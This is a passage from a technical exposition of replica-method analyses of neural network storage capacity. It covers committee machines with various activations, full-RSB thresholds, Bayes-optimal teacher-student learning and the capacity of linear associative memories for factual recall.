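The Gaussian numbers are the values of τ_l that weights chosen independently of the data would produce, and D measures how far these values are from giving the right output. For K = 1, this is Gardner's formula, with E[D²] = 1/2.

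For K = 3, the majority is already positive half the time, and then D = 0. With probability 3/8, two entries are negative. Moving the one nearer to zero up to zero is enough, and the average D² is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363. With probability 1/8, all three are negative. The two nearest to zero must then move to zero, and the average D² is 2 − 2√3/π ≈ 0.897. Hence E[D²] ≈ 0.248 and α_RS ≈ 4.02.

When K is large, a losing vote typically loses by a number of votes of order √K, so about that many entries have to change sign. The √K negative entries closest to zero lie within a distance of order 1/√K of it. Moving each costs order 1/K, and the total is of order 1/√K. The RS capacity therefore grows like √K. Stojnic (2023), in *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons*, calculated the constant:

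α_RS ≈ 6√(2/π) · √K ≈ 4.79√K.

This growth is impossible. Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin had extended Cover's counting argument to such networks in 1989. A hidden unit with N/K weights can produce at most C(P, N/K) labellings of the patterns, so the whole layer can produce at most C(P, N/K)^K internal representations. Each of them determines one set of outputs. To fit typical random labels, the network needs about 2^P different sets of outputs, and for large N the two numbers are equal when

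αK log(αK) − (αK − 1) log(αK − 1) = α log 2.

The solution α is an upper bound on the capacity. It equals 2 for K = 1 and grows like log K/log 2. For K = 1,000 it is about 15, whereas the RS growth law gives about 150. Physicists calculated the RS capacity in the early 1990s, noticed that it contradicted this bound, and turned to 1RSB, which lowered the prediction.

The RS value is a rigorous upper bound on the capacity for every odd K. Stojnic (2023) proved this in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer*, using Gordon-type comparison inequalities. For K = 3 and K = 5, this was the first improvement on the counting bound in over 30 years. He then "lifted" the argument with the same exponential device that improves the bound for negative margins, and obtained a bound lower than the counting bound for every odd K above 1.

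| Hidden units K | RS capacity | Counting bound | Lifted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.02 | 5.42 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 5.77 | 6.43 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 7.31 | 7.05 | 4.39 |

The RS value exceeds the counting bound from K = 7 onwards and the lifted bound at K = 3, so it cannot be the true capacity in those cases. These bounds only limit the capacity from above, and the lifted bound still grows like log K, which is faster than physicists expect the capacity to grow.

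That expectation is growth of order √(log K). Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, derived it by counting convex pieces instead of measuring the total solution volume. For large K, the logarithm of the number of pieces that hold most of the volume, divided by N, is

log K − π²α²/256,

up to terms of order log α. It reaches zero at

α_c ≈ (16/π) √(log K).

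The logarithm of the total number of non-empty pieces vanishes at the same load, which supports identifying it with the capacity.

This calculation also assumes replica symmetry, but between pieces. Two weight vectors have one overlap if they are in the same piece and another if they are in different pieces, much as in a 1RSB calculation. The assumption is slightly unstable at finite K, because stability requires a negative value for a quantity that is about √2/(π³K). This quantity tends to zero as K grows, so the solution becomes marginally stable. Monasson and Zecchina checked only the two types of fluctuation that usually cause instability, and the constant 16/π remains a prediction. For the parity machine, the same approach gives a capacity of log K/log 2. The counting bound applies to any rule for combining the hidden signs, and the parity machine is predicted to reach it to leading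 order.

### Activations with a finite capacity

The unlimited growth with K comes from the jump in the sign function. To see why, let K go to infinity after N. The sum that determines the output then has many independent terms and is Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. For two replicas with overlap q, the covariance of their sums is

Δ(q) = Cov(ψ(x), ψ(y)),

where x and y are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation q. The replica calculation is the same as for the perceptron, except that Δ(q) replaces q in the constraint term:

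F = min over q of { α E log H(u√(Δ(q)/(Δ(1) − Δ(q)))) + q/(2(1 − q)) + ½ log(1 − q) }.

Near q = 1, Δ(1) − Δ(q) is about Δ′(1)(1 − q). The same expansion as for the perceptron then gives the RS capacity,

α_RS = 2Δ′(1)/Δ(1) = 2 E[ψ′(x)²]/Var ψ(x).

For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ψ(x) = max(0, x), the slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so E[ψ′²] = 1/2. The variance of ψ(x) is (π − 1)/(2π), which gives a capacity of 2π/(π − 1) ≈ 2.93. Linear units have a capacity of 2, and no activation has a lower one, because the variance of a function of a Gaussian variable never exceeds the function's mean squared slope.

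For sign units, Δ(q) = (2/π) arcsin q, which has infinite slope at q = 1. A tiny change in the weights flips the hidden units whose τ_l is close to zero. As q approaches 1, the outputs of two replicas therefore become alike much more slowly than their weights do, and the RS capacity has no finite limit.

The Gaussian approximation can fail for narrow networks. With three ReLU units, for example, all three are inactive for one random pattern in eight, and their sum is then exactly zero. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point out in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (2020) that such concentrations of probability at a single value disappear at infinite width, so a network with only a few hidden units may behave noticeably differently from an infinitely wide one.

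A finite RS capacity is not necessarily correct. The stability condition for these networks is

α(1 − q)² { Δ′(q)² E[f″(h)²] + Δ″(q) E[f′(h)²] } < 1,

where f(h) = log H(h/√(Δ(1) − Δ(q))) and h is Gaussian with variance Δ(q). The perceptron has only the first term, since its Δ(q) is simply q. The second is positive for any nonlinear activation when q > 0. It reflects the fact that a change in the overlap also changes how strongly the outputs respond to further changes. For the activations studied so far, the condition fails at 65% to 76% of capacity.

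### The full-RSB calculation

Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi calculated the thresholds with full RSB in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*. They approximate the continuous overlap function q(x) by a staircase with 100 steps of symmetry breaking. The overlaps q_0 < q_1 < … < q_k describe clusters within clusters, and the numbers m_s mark where the steps occur. They start from a guess for the staircase and improve it in a loop:

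- Start inside the smallest clusters, where the logarithm of the fraction of solutions that survive a new pattern is f_k(h) = log H(h/√(Δ(1) − Δ(q_k))). The mean output for this pattern is −h.
- Work outwards with f_s(h) = (1/m_s) log E exp(m_s f_{s+1}(h + z)), where z is Gaussian with variance Δ(q_{s+1}) − Δ(q_s). This combines the clusters at one level into the cluster that contains them.
- Work back inwards to find the distribution of h at each level, and calculate the mean square M_s of the slope f_s′(h).
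- Set the off-diagonal entries of the inverse overlap matrix to −αΔ′(q_s)M_s, and invert it to get new overlaps.

When the overlaps stop changing, they adjust the two ends of the sloping part of q(x) and repeat the loop. Two such adjustments are usually enough. As the number of steps grows, the outward recursion becomes the equation that Parisi found for spin glasses,

∂f/∂q = −½ Δ′(q) [ ∂²f/∂h² + x(q) (∂f/∂h)² ],

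with an additional factor of Δ′(q).

Putting the largest overlap equal to 1 directly leads to awkward numerics, so they extrapolate the inverse pressure to zero, as they do for negative margins. The results, with α_c for the full-RSB threshold, are:

| Activation | RS becomes unstable | RS threshold | 1RSB threshold | α_c | Excess of RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 | 10.7% |
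| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 | 2.2% |
| erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 | 3.3% |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 | 1.7% |

The tanh and erf functions are smooth versions of the sign function, and Swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), is a smooth version of ReLU. With 1,000 weights, a wide ReLU tree can store about 2,650 random labels, but the RS formula gives 2,934. One step of symmetry breaking removes nearly all of this error, leaving a threshold that is 0.5% too high for ReLU and less than 0.1% too high for the others.

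"Exact" in the paper's title means the calculation allows for full RSB. The figures still depend on a straight-line fit and the unproved pressure law, but there is separate evidence that the law applies here. Silvio Franz and colleagues found in 2019 that tree committee machines with several activations share the critical behaviour of jammed spheres. In the full-RSB solution, the gap between the largest overlap and 1 closes as a power of the remaining load, with an exponent of about 1.416, compared with 1 for the perceptron with κ ≥ 0.

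Stojnic extended his method to general activations in *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024) and a companion paper on wide networks. According to Annesi and colleagues, his results are compatible with the RS, 1RSB and 2RSB values. So successive levels of his hierarchy of inequalities seem to correspond to successive steps of symmetry breaking, as they do for the negative-margin perceptron.

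Annesi and colleagues also trained ReLU trees with 100 hidden units and N = 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 weights, using gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss for up to 100,000 passes through the data. As N grew, the success rate fell more steeply, and the drop came clearly below α = 2.65. They plot this shortfall but do not extrapolate it to a limiting load, so the size of the gap for large networks is unknown, as is whether a better algorithm could close it. The local entropy method is little help here. It predicts the algorithmic limit quite well for binary weights, but simple algorithms easily exceed the limit it predicts for continuous weights.

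### Fully connected networks

RS does much worse when all the hidden units share their inputs. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, carried out the RS and 1RSB calculations for infinite width, with half of the c_l equal to +1 and half to −1. They found a division of labour among the hidden units, in which any two weight vectors, each multiplied by its unit's c_l, have an overlap of −1/(K − 1). This is the most negative overlap that every pair among K vectors can share, and it makes the vectors sum to zero.

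The cancellation removes the linear part of the activation from the output. That part depends on the weights only through the sum of these vectors, which has N components, far too few to fit a number of patterns proportional to NK. The RS capacity per weight becomes

α_RS = 2 (E[ψ′²] − (E ψ′)²) / (Var ψ − (E ψ′)²).

Without the two (E ψ′)² terms, this is the formula for the tree. For ψ(x) = x², which has no linear part, these terms vanish, so the tree and the fully connected machine have the same RS capacity.

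| Activation | Tree, RS | Fully connected, RS | Fully connected, 1RSB | Excess of RS over 1RSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 5.504 | 3.812 | 44% |
| erf | 2.451 | 7.223 | 4.186 | 73% |
| x² | 4 | 4 | 3.375 | 19% |

RS fails here because the network has a symmetry that the tree lacks, in which exchanging two hidden units with the same c_l turns any solution into another solution. At low loads, a solution and its rearranged copies lie in one connected region, and corresponding hidden units in two typical replicas have zero overlap. At higher loads, the region splits, and the copies end up in different parts.

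For ReLU and x², this split happens continuously at α ≈ 0.897 and 0.785, respectively. The RS solution becomes unstable at the same loads, which are less than a quarter of the corresponding 1RSB capacities. For erf, as for other odd activations, the symmetric solution always remains stable against small changes. At α ≈ 4.142, a different solution, with an overlap of about 0.59, takes over abruptly and is already unstable. RS therefore holds almost up to the 1RSB capacity of 4.186, but the RS formula gives a capacity of 7.223. In earlier replica calculations for sign units, the capacity per weight of the fully connected machine also grows like √(log K).

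### A single unit with an oscillating output

An activation that repeatedly rises and falls can break up the solution set without any hidden units. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, study a perceptron whose output is

−sgn sin(πv/δ), with v = w·ξ/√N.

The output alternates between −1 and +1 in bands of width δ, much as in the oscillating perceptron of Benatti and colleagues, but here the weights are +1 or −1.

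Every weight vector gives a random label with probability 1/2, so the first-moment bound is α = 1 for every δ. The RS capacity, the load at which the free entropy reaches zero, lies between two known limits. When δ is very large, only the change of sign at v = 0 matters, and the capacity is the proven value of 0.833 for the ordinary binary perceptron. As δ tends to zero, the allowed values of v become more fragmented and the RS capacity rises to 1, which a second-moment argument confirms. The argument works because the outputs of two different weight vectors then usually lie many bands apart, which makes their labels practically independent.

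It is a poor guide to which solutions an algorithm can find. Consider m candidate solutions that all have nearly the same large overlap with one another. For very small δ, all m satisfy a given constraint with probability 2^(−m), even though they are close together. There are only about 2^N such groups, up to a factor with a small exponent, so the expected number that satisfy all αN constraints is about 2^(N − mαN), which vanishes when α > 1/m. Since m can be arbitrarily large, there is an overlap gap at every positive load, and stable algorithms fail at every positive load. Benedetti and colleagues suggest that such problems could be useful in cryptography, which needs functions that are hard to invert.

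At intermediate δ, the RS calculation of the overlap gap itself fails. The threshold for groups of m solutions cannot rise with m, because a gap for m solutions implies one for any larger group. But the RS estimate falls and then rises as m grows, and the corresponding entropy becomes negative. In experiments with 4,000 weights, a message-passing algorithm stopped near the lowest RS estimate of the gap for δ = 1.5, but below it for some smaller values of δ. Benedetti and colleagues suggest that explaining the discrepancy may require replica symmetry breaking.

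## Learning from a teacher network

So far the labels have been random. Suppose instead that a second network, the teacher, produces them. It has the same form as the network being trained, the student, and its weights w* are hidden:

y = sign(w*·ξ/√N).

The teacher's weights satisfy every constraint, so a solution exists at every load and there is no capacity threshold. The load instead determines how closely the solutions resemble the teacher, and the new threshold is the load at which the teacher can be identified from the data. If the student's assumptions match how the data were generated, replica symmetry (RS) holds even if the problem is not convex.

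Let R = w·w*/N be the overlap between a student and the teacher. R is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. As Lucibello and Malatesta explain, the two networks disagree about a new pattern when it falls between their decision boundaries, which has probability

ε = arccos(R)/π.

This is the generalisation error. It is 1/2 for a student that has learned nothing and 0 for one that has found the teacher.

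### The Nishimori identity

Draw the teacher's weights from a distribution P(w), called the prior. Then draw the patterns at random and the labels from a rule P(labels | w), which may include noise. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the teacher's weights given the data is the posterior,

P(w | data) = P(data | w) P(w) / P(data).

A student who knows the prior and the rule can calculate the same posterior and draw weight vectors w(1) and w(2) from it. Given the data, w(1), w(2) and w* are then three independent draws from one distribution. So for any function f,

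E f(w(1), w(2)) = E f(w(1), w*).

This is the Nishimori identity, named after Hidetoshi Nishimori, and it means that the teacher is statistically equivalent to another replica. Physicists call this matched situation Bayes-optimal. For a noiseless perceptron with binary weights, the posterior is uniform over the solutions, as in the storage problem. Taking f to be the overlap gives q = R, so two students resemble each other as much as each resembles the teacher.

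The identity equates two averages, while RS also requires the overlap to stay close to its average. To get this, give the student a weak hint: a noisy view √λ w*_i + z_i of each of the teacher's weights, with λ small and z_i standard Gaussian. Let D again be the covariance matrix of the weights, now under the posterior. In the matched case, the mean overlap grows with the strength of the hint at the rate

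dq/dλ = (1/N) Σ_ij E D_ij².

Since q cannot exceed 1, the average of (1/N²) Σ_ij E D_ij² over λ between s and 2s is at most 1/(Ns). With a million weights and s = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001. It requires only that the student assume the correct prior and rule, whereas Shcherbina and Tirozzi needed convexity to bound the same sum.

This makes the weights nearly uncorrelated for most values of λ. A further argument shows that q is nearly the same for almost all data sets. The hint changes the free entropy by an amount that goes to zero as s does. *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* credits *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) with extending the result to averages over three or more replicas, again for a slightly perturbed model.

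### The binary perceptron with a teacher

A new pattern divides the current solutions into those that label it +1 and those that label it −1. With κ = 0, the two fractions are H(x) and 1 − H(x), where x = u√(q/(1 − q)) and u is a standard Gaussian number. With random labels, a coin toss decides which part survives. With a teacher, the surviving part is the one that contains w*, and w* is equally likely to be any of the solutions. A part of size H therefore survives with probability H, and the average change in the logarithm of the number of solutions is

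E[H log H + (1 − H) log(1 − H)] = 2 E[H(x) log H(x)].

The push on each weight now also leans towards the teacher's value. It is Gaussian with variance r, as before, but its mean is r w*_i instead of zero. Lucibello and Malatesta carry out the replica calculation with the teacher included and obtain

F = extr over q and r of { 2α E[H(x) log H(x)] + E log 2cosh(z√r + r) − r(1 + q)/2 },

with the fixed-point equations

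q = E tanh(z√r + r),

r = 2α/(1 − q) · E[φ(x)²/H(x)].

At q = 1/2, a new pattern typically multiplies the number of solutions by e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, compared with 1/e ≈ 0.37 for random labels. The first pattern removes half of the solutions in both problems, but with a teacher, later patterns remove a smaller and smaller fraction because more of the remaining students already classify them correctly.

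Solving the equations for 1,000 weights gives these values, up to factors that are not exponential in N:

| Patterns | Overlap q | New patterns misclassified | Typical number of solutions at this overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 | 0.55 | 31% | e^115 |
| 1,221 | 0.68 | 26% | e^9 |
| 1,369 | 0.77 | 22% | none (formula gives e^(−46)) |

The equations always have a second solution, q = 1 with F = 0, which represents the teacher alone. As long as the imperfect students have positive free entropy, exponentially many of them fit the data as well as the teacher does. Their free entropy reaches zero at α ≈ 1.245. Beyond that load, only the teacher fits the data, so the overlap jumps from about 0.69 to 1 and the generalisation error drops from about 26% to zero.

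The transition is abrupt because no students are very close to the teacher, for the same reason that a planted solution of the two-sided problem is isolated.

An elementary average already proves that the teacher is unique at somewhat higher loads. The expected number of students with overlap R is about

exp{ N [ h(R) + α log(1 − arccos(R)/π) ] },

where h is the entropy function from the two-sided problem. For α above about 1.448 the exponent is negative at every R below 1. Between 1.245 and 1.448, the expected number of imperfect students still grows exponentially even though a typical data set has none, just as the first-moment bound overestimates the storage capacity. No method could succeed below α = 1, because each label supplies at most one bit and the teacher has N of them.

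### When the data suffice but algorithms fail

The imperfect fixed point persists past α = 1.245, up to α ≈ 1.492. Its free entropy is negative in this range, but algorithms can still get stuck at it.

*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version of approximate message passing (AMP) for such problems. The algorithm's progress follows the two fixed-point equations, iterated from q = 0. Each iteration calculates r from the second equation and then a new q from the first. The overlap q rises until it reaches a fixed point. With 1,369 patterns for 1,000 weights, it stops at 0.77, and the algorithm misclassifies 22% of new patterns, although the teacher is the only weight vector that fits the data.

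The range between the two loads is called the hard phase. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues estimate numerically, without rigorous error bounds, that it runs from 1.249 to 1.493. Solving the equations above gives 1.245 for the lower end. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that does better than AMP in the hard phase, and they tend to think none exists. Physicists had earlier speculated that algorithms that sample from the posterior would stay trapped up to an even higher load, about 1.628. RS does not settle that question, because the Nishimori identity applies to draws from the whole posterior, and a sampler trapped far from the teacher does not produce such draws.

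Other weights and outputs give quite different results. If each teacher weight is either zero or Gaussian, there is no jump, and AMP reaches the smallest possible error at every load. There is a jump, and AMP falls short of the smallest possible error at some loads, when the teacher has binary weights and its label is sign(|v| − K), where v = w*·ξ/√N. With K ≈ 0.674, which makes the two labels equally common, the data determine w* from α = 1, the lowest load that counting allows, except for its overall sign, which never affects the labels. AMP does no better than guessing in the lower part of the hard phase and recovers the rule perfectly only above α ≈ 1.566. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues also trained a standard network with two hidden layers on these labels. It learned the rule only approximately and needed far more data.

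### A proof for every load

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the RS formula for Bayes-optimal generalised linear models under some mild conditions. In such a model, the output is a function of v, possibly with noise. The pattern entries must be independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded third moments. The prior must have a finite third moment. The output function must be continuous almost everywhere and satisfy a moment condition. The output must either include some Gaussian noise, however weak, or take only whole-number values, which covers class labels.

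Let ρ be the mean square of a teacher weight. The theorem states that the free entropy converges to

sup over q in [0, ρ] of inf over r ≥ 0 of { ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2 }.

Both functions are free entropies of estimation problems with one unknown number. For ψ(r), the problem is to estimate a single weight X from √r X plus standard Gaussian noise. For Ψ(q), it is to estimate a Gaussian number W from one output of the model with v = √q V + √(ρ − q) W, where V is another Gaussian number, given to the student. For binary weights and sign outputs, the formula reduces to the one above, apart from a constant log 2, which appears because the prior gives each weight vector probability 2^(−N).

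The proof connects the real problem to the one-number problems through a family of intermediate problems, indexed by t from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the student is given the original data. As t increases, the part of v that depends on the patterns is multiplied by √(1 − t), and Gaussian numbers V and W replace it. The student also receives an increasingly clear direct observation of each weight. At t = 1, nothing connects the weights, and the free entropy is a sum of ψ and Ψ terms.

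It remains to track how the free entropy changes along the way. Its derivative with respect to t is

r(t)(q(t) − ρ)/2 plus a remainder,

where r(t) and q(t) set how quickly the two kinds of substitute information arrive. The remainder is the average of a product, and one factor of this product is Q − q(t), with Q the overlap between student and teacher. Older interpolation methods fixed the rates in advance. Here the path adapts: q(t) is chosen at every t to equal the mean of Q, which means solving a differential equation. Since Q stays close to its mean, the remainder vanishes. This is where the proof needs the Nishimori identity and a small hint like the one above.

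Keeping r(t) constant then gives a lower bound on the free entropy. For the upper bound, r(t) follows q(t) through the fixed-point equation, and the proof uses the fact that ψ and Ψ are convex functions of one variable. This convexity does not depend on the shape of the solution set, and the theorem holds for binary weights at every load. The theorem also gives the overlap with the teacher for almost every α, and hence the smallest achievable generalisation error. Physicists had predicted the jump for binary weights decades earlier with the replica method.

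### Teachers with many layers

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended the replica calculation to networks whose hidden layers are about as wide as the input. Such a network with d inputs has on the order of d² weights, and the number of patterns n is also proportional to d². The teacher has the same architecture as the student, with random weights, and its output is a number with Gaussian noise.

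The function computed by a teacher with one hidden layer has a linear part, a quadratic part and higher parts. The linear part has d unknown coefficients, so d² patterns determine it almost perfectly. The quadratic part has about d²/2, and the student can learn some of it. The cubic part has about d³/6, too many to learn one by one. Below a critical value of n/d², the best student learns a quadratic approximation of the teacher, and the rest acts as noise. Above that value, the student's hidden units begin to align with individual units of the teacher, which lets it learn from all the higher parts at once. This alignment is called specialisation. Units with a stronger effect on the output specialise first, and with two hidden layers the first layer specialises before the second.

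In this calculation RS is the safest assumption, because student and teacher match. The doubtful steps lie elsewhere:

- The outputs of several students on a new pattern are assumed to be jointly Gaussian. Simulations support this.
- For activations with no quadratic part, such as tanh, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues conjecture that the formula for one hidden layer is exact, and they have a partial proof. They are also confident about any number of layers if the activation has neither a linear nor a quadratic part.
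- For ReLU, the calculation replaces a complicated distribution of matrices with a simpler one that has the same second moments. They cannot say whether the result is exact. For a purely quadratic activation, where a rigorous answer exists, their formula seems to predict specialisation in some narrow networks that should have none. The free entropies differ by at most about 1%, and the discrepancy may be a numerical error.

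Algorithms again fall short of the optimum. When all hidden units have the same output weight, a posterior sampler and the training algorithm Adam, both started at random, stall before the hidden units specialise. The time they need to escape appears to grow exponentially with d.

The Nishimori identity explains the height of one plateau. Let the outputs of the teacher and of one sampled student each have variance A, and let their covariance be B. Their mean squared difference is 2(A − B). Averaging s sampled students reduces the error to (1 + 1/s)(A − B), which approaches A − B as s grows. For ReLU, Adam stalls at 2(A − B), the error of a single sampled student. A student with five times as many hidden units as the teacher stalls at about 1.2(A − B), as if it were averaging five sampled students. For tanh, Adam comes close to A − B even without the extra units.

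### Wrong assumptions and random labels

The results so far assume that the student uses the correct prior and labelling rule. For example, suppose there are no patterns, and the student observes each binary weight of the teacher plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the student uses the correct variance, q and R are both 0.55. If it assumes almost no noise, every draw from its posterior is the same vector, made up of the signs of the observations. Then q = 1 but R is only 0.68, so agreement between students no longer measures agreement with the teacher.

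RS holds in this example because the weights are independent of one another. In general, however, the identity used in the proofs no longer holds when an assumption is wrong, and Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues state that their formula does not hold outside the Bayes-optimal setting. Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz developed their theorem on log-concave measures largely to control overlaps in such mismatched problems. Ordinary training is also mismatched, because it picks one low-loss weight vector instead of sampling from the posterior.

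Random labels are an extreme mismatch, because the student's posterior is based on the assumption that some perceptron produced the labels, when they were actually drawn at random. Any fixed weight vector has an overlap close to zero with the solutions, so R = 0 for any choice of teacher, but q is positive at every load above zero.

The teacher's weights are a planted solution, so every labelling it produces has at least one solution, and labellings with many solutions are more likely than those with few. With 1,000 weights and 981 patterns, a teacher's labelling typically has about e^115 solutions. A random labelling almost never has any, because the load of 0.981 is above the storage threshold of 0.833.

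## Linear associative memory

In the storage problems so far, every label is +1 or −1. Recalling a fact instead means choosing one answer out of many. For example, a network asked for the capital of France must rank "Paris" above every other city. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) studies the simplest network that can do this and uses replica symmetry (RS) to calculate how many facts it can store. The RS threshold is correct for both the convex and non-convex versions of the problem, although the proof for the non-convex version covers only a simplified form.

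There are p inputs e_1, …, e_p and p targets u_1, …, u_p, all independent vectors of d standard Gaussian numbers. The memory is a d × d matrix W. It turns the input e_μ into the vector We_μ, and the score of a candidate answer u_ρ is the inner product u_ρ·We_μ. W stores association μ if the right target gets the highest score:

u_μ·We_μ > u_ρ·We_μ for every ρ ≠ μ.

With d = 150 and p = 1,500, this makes 22,500 weights and about 2.2 million inequalities.

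The model is a simplified version of how transformers, the networks behind large language models, store facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, showed that shallow transformers can combine such memories to store nearly as many facts as their size allows. They also proved that a simple matrix stores all p associations when d² is at least a constant times p (log p)⁴. Their proof did not settle the true limit, and their experiments suggested that a smaller power of the logarithm would be enough.

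### Shared targets and the decoupled problem

Every target appears in every constraint. "Paris", for example, is the right answer for one input and a wrong answer for the other p − 1. If its vector is unusually long, its scores are unusually large in magnitude for all the inputs.

This spoils the first step of the replica method, which requires the probability that n fixed weight matrices satisfy all the constraints. For the perceptron, that probability is a product of identical factors, one per pattern. Here it doesn't factorise, and even n = 1 is hard. Given W and the targets, the p scores for a random input are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance of two of them is u_ρ·WWᵀu_σ. For a typical W, each covariance between different targets is close to zero. But the full covariance matrix has rank at most d, while p independent scores would need rank p. With 1,500 targets in 150 dimensions,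 the scores are far from independent as a group, and no closed formula gives the probability that the correct target scores highest for every input.

Giorlandino and colleagues therefore study a decoupled version of the problem, in which every input has its own list of p freshly drawn candidates, so there are p² candidate vectors instead of p. The constraints for different inputs now have only W in common, and the probability is again a product of p identical factors. They conjecture that decoupling does not affect the capacity threshold.

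The right measure of load follows from a symmetry argument. For a fixed W, the p candidates of one input are interchangeable, so the right one wins with probability 1/p. The p inputs are independent in the decoupled problem, and the mean solution volume is

E V = (1/p)^p = e^(−p log p).

There are d² weights, so the exponent per weight is −α with

α = p log p / d².

The load α is also the number of nats (1.44 bits each) stored per weight. There are p! ways to pair p inputs with p targets, so specifying one pairing takes log p! ≈ p log p nats.

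### The free entropy and the threshold of 1/2

Multiplying W by a positive number doesn't change which candidate wins. We can therefore treat W as a vector with d² entries and fix its length, as on the sphere. The weight term is again ½ log det Q, where Q contains the overlaps between n replicas of W.

For the constraint term, let P(Q) be the probability that the right candidate wins in all n replicas. Given an input e, the scores of one candidate in replicas a and b are Gaussian, with covariance proportional to W(a)e·W(b)e. This depends on e, but for large d it is close to the overlap q_ab for nearly every e, unless a few directions dominate the matrices. A matrix of rank one, for example, turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, and the multiple varies widely between inputs. Giorlandino and colleagues assume that such matrices do not affect the result. Then

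E Vⁿ ≈ ∫ dQ exp{ d² [ ½ log det Q + α log P(Q)/log p ] }.

The ratio log P(Q)/log p has a finite limit because P(Q) is a power of p. P(Q) is 1/p when all n replicas coincide and p^(−n) when they are orthogonal.

Under RS, write each candidate's score as √q η + √(1 − q) x. The number η is common to all solutions, while x varies from one solution to another. Letting n → 0 gives

F(α) = min over q of { ½ log(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) + α G(q) },

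where G(q) is the large-p limit of (1/log p) E log P, and P is now the probability, over the x's alone, that the right candidate wins.

To find G, recall that the largest of p standard Gaussian numbers is about √(2 log p). This is the bar that the right candidate has to clear. Its own η is a single number of order 1, so x has to do nearly all the work:

x ≥ √(2 log p/(1 − q)).

The Gaussian tail e^(−x²/2) gives this a probability of about p^(−1/(1−q)). The competitors could be low instead, but that is much less likely, because lowering the highest competitor by a fixed percentage would require holding down a number of competitors that grows as a power of p. Hence G(q) = −1/(1 − q). Giorlandino and colleagues need this formula only near q = 1, where they confirm it with matching upper and lower bounds.

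The rest is short. The bracket becomes

½ log(1 − q) + (q − 2α)/(2(1 − q)),

and its derivative is (q − 2α)/(2(1 − q)²). The minimum is therefore at q = 2α, and

F(α) = ½ log(1 − 2α).

The overlap grows in proportion to the load and reaches 1 at α = 1/2, where F falls to −∞, so this is the capacity threshold. For small α, F ≈ −α − α², slightly below the exponent −α of the mean volume, as Jensen's inequality requires. At capacity the matrix holds half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per weight, compared with 2 bits for a perceptron with κ = 0.

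Gardner's formula leads to the same threshold. If the right candidate has to score above √(2 log p), the problem resembles a perceptron with d² weights, p patterns and margin κ = √(2 log p). For a large margin, the capacity is about 1/(1 + κ²) patterns per weight, here about 1/(2 log p), which is again α = 1/2. At capacity, nearly every pattern in a large-margin perceptron sits exactly at the margin, which suggests that nearly every right candidate scores just above √(2 log p).

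### How the best matrix beats the Hebbian rule

The simple matrix that Nichani and colleagues analysed follows the Hebbian rule, which adds one term per association:

W = Σ_μ u_μ e_μᵀ.

Scale the scores so that a right answer scores 1 on average. The terms for the other associations add noise with variance p/d² = α/log p to every score, right or wrong. Among p competitors, the highest score is then about √(2α). But the right answers are noisy too, and the lowest of the p right answers scores about 1 − √(2α). The rule stores everything only if

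1 − √(2α) > √(2α), or α < 1/8.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that the Hebbian matrix stores all the associations when α is below 1/8. Between 1/8 and 1/2, the correct answer for a typical input still scores higher than its competitors, because 1 > √(2α). The rule fails to store every association in this range because a small minority of inputs get a wrong answer by chance, and their share vanishes as p grows.

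The Hebbian rule reaches only a quarter of the capacity of the best matrix because it does not adjust for how much help each association needs. With p = 1,000, a correct answer must score above about 3.7, measured in standard deviations of the competing scores. At its own capacity, the Hebbian matrix raises correct answers to 7.4 on average, twice that threshold, so that even the lowest-scoring one clears it. The best matrix raises each correct answer just enough to clear the threshold.

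Giorlandino and colleagues saw this in trained matrices with d = 150. A matrix could store an association by raising the right answer's score, lowering the competitors' scores, or both. At loads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the competitors' scores kept the standard Gaussian shape, and the right answers' scores moved into its upper tail. The spread of the right answers' scores was much smaller than that of the competitors' scores below capacity, and it grew once the load passed capacity. With the Hebbian rule, the two spreads are equal at every load.

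### Why finite networks store more

For d = 150, the threshold α = 1/2 means p log p = 11,250, or about 1,530 associations. The Hebbian rule's threshold is about 460. Trained networks of this size store more than 1,530 because the asymptotic formula converges extremely slowly.

The error comes from the bar. √(2 log p) overestimates the largest of p Gaussian numbers by an amount that shrinks only like log log p/√(log p). At finite p it also pays to push a few competitors down, which the limiting calculation could ignore. Barnfield and colleagues estimate the combined effect in a simplified model that treats all p² combinations of a candidate and an input as independent Gaussian vectors. The threshold then has the same geometric form as the RS capacity of the committee machine:

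d² = p · E[D²],

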